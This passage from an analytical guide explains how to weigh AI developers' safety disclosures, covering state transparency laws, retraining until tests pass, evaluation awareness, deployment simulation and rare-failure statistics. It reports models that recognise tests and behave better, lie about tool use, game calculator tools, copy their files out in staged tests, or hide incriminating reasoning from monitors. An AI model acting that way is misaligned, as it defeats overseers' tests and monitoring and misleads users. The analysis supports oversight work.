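| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results at each release | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents, within 15 days |
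| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | The same, with incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same, with incidents within 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The three state laws are binding and share much of their wording. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a common regulatory model for the states.

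The definitions in these laws leave out much of what a forecaster would want. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a public report when a developer makes a model available to third parties. A model that only the developer's staff use needs no public report, however capable it is. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it, undermines the developer's controls or monitoring, and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state may therefore never learn of an attempted escape that staff stop in time, and the reports it does receive are exempt from public records requests. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois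 from 2029. These totals can improve a base rate for all frontier models, but they can't change the forecast for one system relative to another.

Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The additional duties for large developers apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. The risk to their reputation probably deters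 these companies more than the fines do.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that preceded the signed act, gives auditors access to the unredacted versions of published documents. It forbids developers to make payment depend on the result and requires them to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Auditors judge whether the developer complied with the law. A clean audit would make it more likely that the public summary matches the internal documents, but a developer can comply in full and still release a dangerous model.

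New York may produce more direct evidence. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. Some of these rules may not last. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that no federal statute yet overrides them, but that a bill before Congress would bar new state requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

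### Retraining until the model passes

Business Standard notes that in-house testing lets developers find weaknesses during training and correct them before release. This is a real benefit, but it can make a passed test weaker evidence of safety. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, every released model will have passed, whether or not it is safe.

Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. "Dangerous" here means having the fault the test is designed to detect. Far more models have such a fault than will cause a catastrophe, so the prior can be as high as 20%. A dangerous model passes 20% of the time and a safe one 90%, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 20/90, or 0.22. A pass therefore lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 5%.

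Now suppose the developer can test the model up to five times. After each failure it retrains the model, which changes the model's answers enough to make the next test independent but doesn't remove the fault. A dangerous model fails all five tests with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it eventually passes 67% of the time. A safe model is almost certain to pass. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.67, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 14%. With ten attempts, a pass would lower it only to 18%, making the result almost worthless as evidence.

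Retraining may also remove the fault. If each round has a 50% chance of doing so, a pass within five attempts lowers the chance of danger to about 7%, nearly as low as after a pass on the first attempt.

| What the forecaster knows | Chance of danger if retraining repairs nothing | Chance of danger if each retraining has an even chance of repairing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed at the first attempt | 5% | 5% |
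| It passed within five attempts | 14% | 7% |
| It passed within five attempts, after at least one failure | 54% | 11% |
| It passed within five attempts, then passed a new test | 4% | 2% |
| It passed within five attempts, then failed a new test | 57% | 36% |

The third row shows why the number of failed attempts matters. A safe model seldom fails, so a failure followed by a pass is a bad sign unless something was repaired in between. Anyone who knows only that the model passed within five attempts has to use 14%, which is an average over the many models that passed on the first attempt and the few that passed later. The developer knows which group its model belongs to. None of the three state laws lists failed earlier versions among the required contents of a public summary.

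A forecaster can learn whether a repair removed the fault from tests that played no part in training. The last two rows assume such a test, as accurate as the first but with unrelated errors. One pass on it is stronger evidence than the whole series of passes on the original. The new test has to differ in more than its wording. In a paper published on 13 November 2026 and described by Business Standard, Anthropic warned that a model may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after several follow-up questions. A developer that retrained such a model on single questions could achieve a perfect refusal rate without removing the fault. Anthropic recommends simulated conversations in which another AI model plays the user, so that the exchange develops differently each time. It counts the tested model as failing if that model gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

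It is difficult to keep a test separate from training. If a model fails a held-back test and the developer uses the result to guide more training, the test is no longer held back and the developer needs a new one. In the exchange about Claude 4, a co-author said that Anthropic did not keep tests and training completely separate. When the team had used a lot of information from one test in training, it gave more attention to others. Another co-author said that the team had not repeatedly trained the model against its misconduct assessment, apart from ordinary matters such as refusing harmful requests. If so, Claude 4's misconduct results are closer to the first row of the table than to the second, although outsiders can rely only on the developer's statement.

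A repair is also more likely to be real if the developer can explain what caused the fault and show that removing the cause also improved behaviour it hadn't trained the model on. The developer can also publish the results for each version it tested. A steady decline in many related problems across those versions suggests a real repair. If the model suddenly passes one test but doesn't improve on similar ones, that suggests it has learned the test.

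### When silence is bad news

System cards leave out many results, and the omissions may themselves be evidence. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, show why withholding information can be as damaging as disclosing something bad.

Suppose five developers have private test results that put the chance of a certain harm at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Everyone knows that all five have run the test, and anyone who publishes must publish the true figure. If all stay silent, outsiders will assume the average, 3%, for each. The developers at 1% and 2% would look better if they published, so they do. Outsiders now know that the silent ones average 4%, so the developer at 3% publishes too. The remaining two average 4.5%, so the developer at 4% also publishes. Only the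 developer at 5% remains silent, and outsiders correctly assume 5%.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed how this reasoning fails when outsiders aren't sure that the silent party knows anything. Suppose there is an even chance that a given developer never ran the test. A silent developer may then have no result, in which case its risk is 3% on average, or it may have a bad one. In equilibrium, developers whose tests show a risk of 1%, 2% or 3% publish, and those whose tests show 4% or 5% don't. A silent developer's expected risk is (0.5 × 3% + 0.1 × 4% + 0.1 × 5%) / 0.7, or about 3.4%. Silence therefore raises the forecast slightly above the average, even when the developer knows its risk is 5%.

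AI developers are often in Dye's situation, because outsiders can't tell whether they ran a particular test. A law that requires summaries of risk assessments shows that some assessment exists, but it covers only the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers' frameworks against practice in other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. If a system card doesn't mention an unusual danger, quite possibly nobody tested for it. In that case, the omission isn't evidence that the danger is absent or that the developer is hiding a result. If forecasters infer a bad result from silence only when they know that a test took place, they may also give developers a reason not to run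 the test.

A developer that has a result may also have an innocent reason for not publishing it. Publishing the details of a biological test might help an attacker, and publishing a training method might help a competitor. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that in New York only large developers must make the fuller disclosures at each release, so a smaller company that publishes no risk summary may have no duty to publish one.

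An undisclosed detail should barely change a harm forecast if almost all test results omit it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a public database of AI test results, reports that 93.9% of results lack the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. If nearly all results in the database come from harmless models, then harmless models' results omit the temperature about 94% of the time. Even if dangerous models' results always omitted it, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.94, or about 1.06. The EvalEval Coalition's guide to the database, *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, recommends treating an undisclosed detail as a claim that the developer intentionally did not make. This is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on a claim, but it is too strict a rule for changing a harm forecast when the detail is one that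 almost everybody omits.

A missing test result is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous when developers normally publish that result. Suppose 95% of developers with harmless models would publish the result of a well-known test for misconduct, but only 70% of those with dangerous models would. An omission is then six times as likely if the model is dangerous (30% versus 5%), which raises a 1% forecast that it is dangerous to 5.7%. A ratio this high is easiest to justify when a developer reported the test for its last three models and says it ran the test again, but gives neither the result nor a reason for omitting it.

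### Admissions against interest

Courts sometimes accept a second-hand statement because it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Forecasters can reason similarly about developers. A company has little reason to invent a finding that its own model lied to testers, whereas a company that reports no problems would like this to be true and would benefit if others believed it.

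This makes the admission easier to believe, but it doesn't determine how far the forecast should move. In the earlier example, 60% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones copied their files to an outside server in a staged test. Suppose developers publish only half of such findings. The admission then appears for 30% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones, so the ratio is still 3, and the forecast rises from 1% to 2.9%, as it would under full reporting. But selective reporting makes the absence of a reported finding weaker evidence that a system is harmless. The ratio in that case is 70/90, or 0.78, compared with 0.5 under full reporting, so the forecast falls to 0.78% instead of 0.5%.

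For this reason a forecaster should usually give an admission its full likelihood ratio and discount a reassurance. But the full ratio applies only if developers of dangerous and harmless systems are equally candid, and a developer that searches hard for problems and publishes them may also be better at fixing them. If developers of harmless systems publish 80% of their bad findings and developers of dangerous systems publish 40%, the admission appears for 24% of dangerous systems and 16% of harmless ones, and the ratio falls to 1.5. METR reasoned similarly when it took some comfort from OpenAI's disclosure of GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct. A forecaster who raised estimates only for developers that published bad results would rank the most secretive companies as the safest.

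### Warnings that a model may be powerful

Some statements that look like admissions of dangerous capability are precautions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biological and chemical capability, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before determining whether the model was capable enough to require them.

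Such a declaration means that the developer could not rule out the capability. Suppose a developer would make it for 95% of models that have the capability and 40% of those that don't. The declaration is then about 2.4 times as likely if the model has the capability, which raises a 50% estimate of the capability to 70%. If a developer would firmly find that the threshold had been crossed for 80% of capable models and 5% of others, that finding would be 16 times as likely for a capable model and would raise the same estimate to 94%. Newspaper headlines rarely distinguish between the two, so forecasters should look for the developer's wording. They should also check whether the developer gives the test result behind a firmer rating, such as the Critical cyber rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

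Warnings about capability also differ from other admissions because they can help to sell the product. A model that hackers could use to do harm sounds useful to companies that need software written or defended, and a developer seeking investment benefits from appearing to be ahead. If commercial motives led developers to make the declaration for 60% of models without the capability, the ratio would fall to 1.6 and the estimate would rise only to 61%. Admitting that a model deceives its users or damages their files has a less obvious commercial advantage, so admissions about propensity generally deserve more trust than admissions about capability.

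The best sign that a developer's warning is sincere is that the developer gives up revenue because of it, for example by delaying a release, refusing paying customers or restricting a profitable feature. A developer is less likely to do these things just for publicity, because they lose it money. Stricter safeguards that ordinary users barely notice are weaker evidence.

Those safeguards also affect the forecast. In the earlier chain of four conditions, the system had a 50% chance of being capable, safeguards had a 20% chance of failing, and the forecast was 1%. If a precautionary declaration raises the chance of capability to 70%, and the new safeguards that come with it halve the chance of failure to 10%, the forecast falls to 0.7%. A developer's announcement that its model may be dangerous can therefore be a reason to lower a harm forecast, provided that the new safeguards work and the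 forecaster hadn't already assumed them.

### How often anyone can check a score

The discussion so far has assumed that developers report their numbers accurately and that readers understand how developers got those numbers. Reuel and colleagues tested whether outsiders could verify this, using about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They looked for the minimum details needed to rerun a test, such as the temperature and the maximum answer length. For tests of AI agents, they also looked for the software set-up, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run.

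At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Every result from tests of agents lacked the plan and the limits. Such details can matter a lot. In the earlier examples, a better scaffold let models solve much harder Cybench tasks, and the treatment of cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon more than twentyfold.

The database had results from both the developer and independent testers for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the independent testers supplied 16.6% of the basic details and the developers supplied 0.0%. Some of the missing information may appear elsewhere in a developer's documents in a form that the database doesn't capture, but a reader who finds only the score can't repeat the test.

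Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several parties had, Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs, but in 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) in which different organisations had reported the same measure. The second rate is more relevant to whether an outside organisation would get the same result as the developer. It is less alarming than it may seem, because the 5% threshold ignores random variation, which can easily produce such a gap on a short benchmark, and the organisations may have used different settings for legitimate reasons.

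The study doesn't show whether developers tend to report higher scores than independent testers. One case suggests how a gap can arise without dishonesty. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark. When Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The released model differed from the announced one, OpenAI had probably used more computing power per answer, and the two tests used different sets of problems. A forecaster who expected the public version to score 25% would have been wrong, although OpenAI may have reported its result correctly.

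The likely direction of any bias depends on the test. A developer benefits from a high score in mathematics or programming and a low score on a test of help with weapons, even though the same general ability contributes to both. So it may use its best scaffold and many attempts on the mathematics and programming tests, but an ordinary set-up on the weapons test. A simple way to detect this is to compare the effort the system card describes for each.

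Uncertainty about how a developer set up a test should reduce the score's effect on the forecast, just as measurement error did for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. If unreported differences in set-up add an error as large as the spread, a score two spreads above the trend raises a 1% forecast to 2.1% instead of 4.3%. An independent result reported with full details can restore much of the lost effect.

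Independent results are scarcest for the tests that forecasters most need. In the database, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The 0.8% figure covers tests that outsiders can run. When a developer writes its own test of whether a model can help make a virus and keeps the questions secret, nobody else can produce a comparable score unless the developer gives them access.

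## Predicting behaviour in use from behaviour in tests

Even an accurate test report can be a poor guide to how a model will behave after release. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests use real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In these tests, GPT-5.4 gave disallowed replies to 16.9% of prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of prompts about sexual content. In ordinary ChatGPT use, disallowed sexual replies were more common than violent ones, at 110.2 per 100,000 compared with 13.7. Treating the test scores as rates in ordinary use would have overestimated the violent replies about 1,200-fold and the sexual ones about 60-fold. GPT-5.4 also gave disallowed replies to 0.0% of test prompts about non-violent crime, but gave 11.4 such replies per 100,000 in use.

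*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates both in tests and in use. OpenAI designed the tests to find weaknesses, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that their error rates don't represent average traffic. But forecasting harm requires the rate in use. Difficult prompts distort estimates of that rate, and even a representative set of prompts is usually too small to contain the rarest failures. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently.

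### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed records of its conversations to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They had AI monitors search its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also counted "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone oversees or grades the model.

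| Measure | Ordinary tests | Replayed conversations | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels the conversation a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests | Within 2.6 times the live rate | 0.018% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | Within 2.6 times the live rate | 0.12% |

The 5.1% figure comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which summarises the same research. The model judged whether a conversation was a test mostly by obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

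In the worst case, ordinary tests could miss nearly all of a model's misbehaviour because the model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes for real and never in those it takes for tests. At GPT-5.2's recognition rates, it would misbehave in at most 0.011% of ordinary test conversations, but in 0.95% of conversations with users and about 0.95% of replayed conversations.

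This assumes that the model always acts on what it recognises, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares several studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff compared reasoning with and without mentions of a test, and also inserted such mentions themselves. They found little effect on the answers of open-weight models. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness of being tested made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about evaluation made models less likely to take covert actions.

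What a model says about being tested is also an incomplete measure of whether it recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models scored as safer after researchers trained them on documents about how evaluations work, although the models never mentioned being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring only a model's output will miss this kind of effect.

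Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic researchers altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its statements that it was being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and direction of awareness's effect varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models' ability to detect a test was only weakly related to how much their behaviour changed, though it studied the change in depth in only one model.

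A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to give good results less weight, but only weak evidence that the model is deceptive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

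Test results are weaker evidence about whether a model is aligned if a misaligned model might recognise the tests and behave well in them. Suppose an aligned model would show a low rate of misbehaviour in 95% of tests, and a misaligned model would do so in 20% if it took the tests for real use. A low rate would then cut a 10% estimate of misalignment to 2.3%. But if there is an 80% chance that a misaligned model would recognise the tests and behave as well as an aligned one, it would show a low rate 80% of the time, and the estimate would fall only to 8.6%. A high rate would raise the estimate to 31%, compared with 64% if the model couldn't recognise the tests.

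### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation uses real conversations as the test. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, proceed in five steps:

1. They draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
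4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user and the model influence each other over a long exchange. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. As with other tests, the results would be weaker evidence if the developer retrained the model until it passed.

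The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracks, 11 are disallowed content and most of the rest are misaligned conduct, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. None of the categories is itself a catastrophe, so the study is evidence about the models' propensity to misbehave, which is one link in the chain from capability to harm.

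The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results for the earlier models are retrospective.

### Which way the rates moved

For a release decision, the most important question is often whether a problem will become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts tests. Across all tracked categories with changes that large, the simulation was correct 84% of the time.

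The comparison with Challenging Prompts depends heavily on one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. The tests gave 0.0% for every model in that category and so predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was still right more often than the tests, in nine of ten cases compared with seven, but the two methods disagreed in only two.

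A forecaster also can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%). If each method is equally accurate for rises and falls, the likelihood ratio for a real rise when the simulation predicts one is about 20/7, or 2.9. For Challenging Prompts it is about 1.5. The same calculation on the larger changes alone gives 12 for the simulation, which would lead a forecaster to trust its predictions too much.

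### The previous model is a strong baseline

Forecasters can also predict a new model's rates without any tests, by assuming they will match the previous model's. Deployment simulation did not beat this assumption overall. Its forecast was better in 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a statistical test found no significant evidence that it was more accurate (p = 0.66).

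That verdict depended partly on correcting an error in the registered analysis, which used 74 per 100,000 as GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts instead of 267.7. The error made the previous-model baseline look worse than it was, so the simulation seemed to have a slight advantage (p = 0.20). Williams and colleagues reported the error and published the results with both numbers.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times for the simulation across the models studied, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates imply that using the previous model's rates as the forecast also gives a median error of about 1.5 times. Simulated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. Fabricated facts are far more common than extremist content in every model, so even a forecast that reuses the previous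 model's rates can correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the correlation was about 0.87 for that forecast and 0.88 for the simulation.

The simulation beat the previous-model baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Part of this pattern is automatic. The baseline assumes no change, so it is least accurate where rates changed most, and a fairly accurate alternative should beat it in most of those categories and lose to it in most of the others. If the simulation had only a 50% chance of beating the baseline in each category, it would still win at least 8 of 11 about 11% of the time.

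Before release, a forecaster knows only how large a change the simulation predicts. Based on the rounded rates, the simulation predicted at least a 1.5-fold change in these eight categories.

| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
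| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's prediction was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in the first four rows, and further from it in the last four. The simulation predicted large falls in seven categories, but the rate rose in three of them. It predicted one large rise, in lying about tools, and that prediction was almost exactly right. Its predictions were off by more than a factor of two in five of the 20 categories, and all five were too low.

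Eight categories from one release are too few to show how far to trust the method. For now, I would give a simulated rise more weight than a simulated fall, and keep the previous model's rate where the simulation shows little change. Suppose a fifth of a 1% harm forecast comes from the model misreporting what its tools did, and this fifth grows in proportion to the misreporting rate. If that rate triples, the forecast rises to 0.8% + 3 × 0.2%, or 1.4%.

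### The calculator-hacking miss

The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled.

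To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In a perfectly realistic simulation, the rates should have matched those in real use. They did not, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real set-ups. The simulation had not used the same software pipeline as live ChatGPT. The researchers say they have since fixed this, and calculate that with a perfectly realistic set-up, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

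The method was better at discovering calculator hacking than at estimating how common it would be. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that model's release. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. If it catches anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations, this result rules out new kinds more common than about 3 per 100,000. The evidence that the audit is this sensitive is that it found one fairly common behaviour in retrospect.

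Even a perfect simulation would have to predict misbehaviour rates that change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that these rates typically varied more within one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model and in what users ask may each explain part of this. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

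### Conversations missing from the sample

The ChatGPT forecasts apply only to the kinds of traffic that the researchers sampled. They used conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files and employees' conversations. They also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. Someone planning a crime may well prefer one of these channels. If half of all use falls outside the sample and misbehaviour is five times as common there, the overall rate is three times the forecast, even if the forecast is exactly right for the sampled traffic.

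Agents are harder to simulate because what they do depends on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 internal Codex tasks, Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then had a second model distinguish real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these resources, which is close to chance, and 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked them.

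OpenAI ran a similar simulation before releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitors relied on that reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

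Outsiders can't use private conversations, but they can try the method on public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. They had OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues compared the two kinds of data and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

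In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably dominate that figure, since errors that large in all six would be hard to reconcile with an overall average of about 3. Two-thirds of the old conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages. The real rates also came from ChatGPT rather than Codex, so the study doesn't show how well WildChat would predict the behaviour of full coding agents.

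Public conversations may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll asked GPT-5.4 to judge replies from 15 models by four developers. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing high-stakes misalignment in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also affects dangerous conduct. But Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as weak refusals, in which case the agreement would be of little help in predicting catastrophes.

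### What 1,000 clean tests leave possible

Even if test conversations perfectly match real use, a clean result sets only a loose limit on rare failures. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the tests are independent. The chance of no failures in m tests is:

(1 − p)^m ≈ e^(−pm)

After m tests without a failure, failure rates up to about 3/m remain plausible, which statisticians call the rule of three. It follows from the usual 95% standard, which rules out any failure rate p that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The chance of no failures in m tests is about e^(−pm), which equals 0.05 when pm = ln 20, or about 3.

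| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A model that passes 1,000 tests could still fail 3 million times in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show this. And 1,000 prompts don't count as 1,000 tests if the testers made them by rewording 20 originals.

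The likelihood ratio is more useful for a forecast than the limit. A model with failure rate p is e^(−pm) times as likely to pass all m tests as a model that never fails. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio for passing 1,000 tests is 0.37, which is moderately reassuring. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the ratio is 0.99, so passing should hardly change the forecast, even though that model would fail 10,000 times in a billion uses.

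Deployment simulation has the same problem at a larger scale. OpenAI says in its summary that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce 5,000 cases in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing this failure, even though it would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations.

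Not every failure causes harm, so a forecaster still has to estimate how often a failure leads to the stated event. But even a very small chance per use can matter. If each use has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the event, a billion uses have a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Under the rule of three, every passed test counts the same, but a model can come closer to failing some tests than others. A model may refuse one request every time and answer another harmfully once in 1,000 tries. Testers who sample only one reply to each request will probably see two refusals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that haven't yet occurred.

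They begin by estimating each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. Testers can measure p by sampling many replies to the same query. If they are looking for one exact reply, they can calculate it much more cheaply from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. They then convert p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Statistical theory says that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, in which the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. If one query in n scores at least ψ, then:

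ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. For a larger number of queries, they rearrange the line and convert the score back into a probability:

ψ = −(ln n + b) / a

p = e^(−e^(−ψ))

The paper prints a minus sign before b in the rearranged line, but a plus sign is what follows from the equation before it.

As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 reaches 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the straight-line trend continues, −ln p falls by another quarter each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

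| Riskiest query in | −ln p | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |

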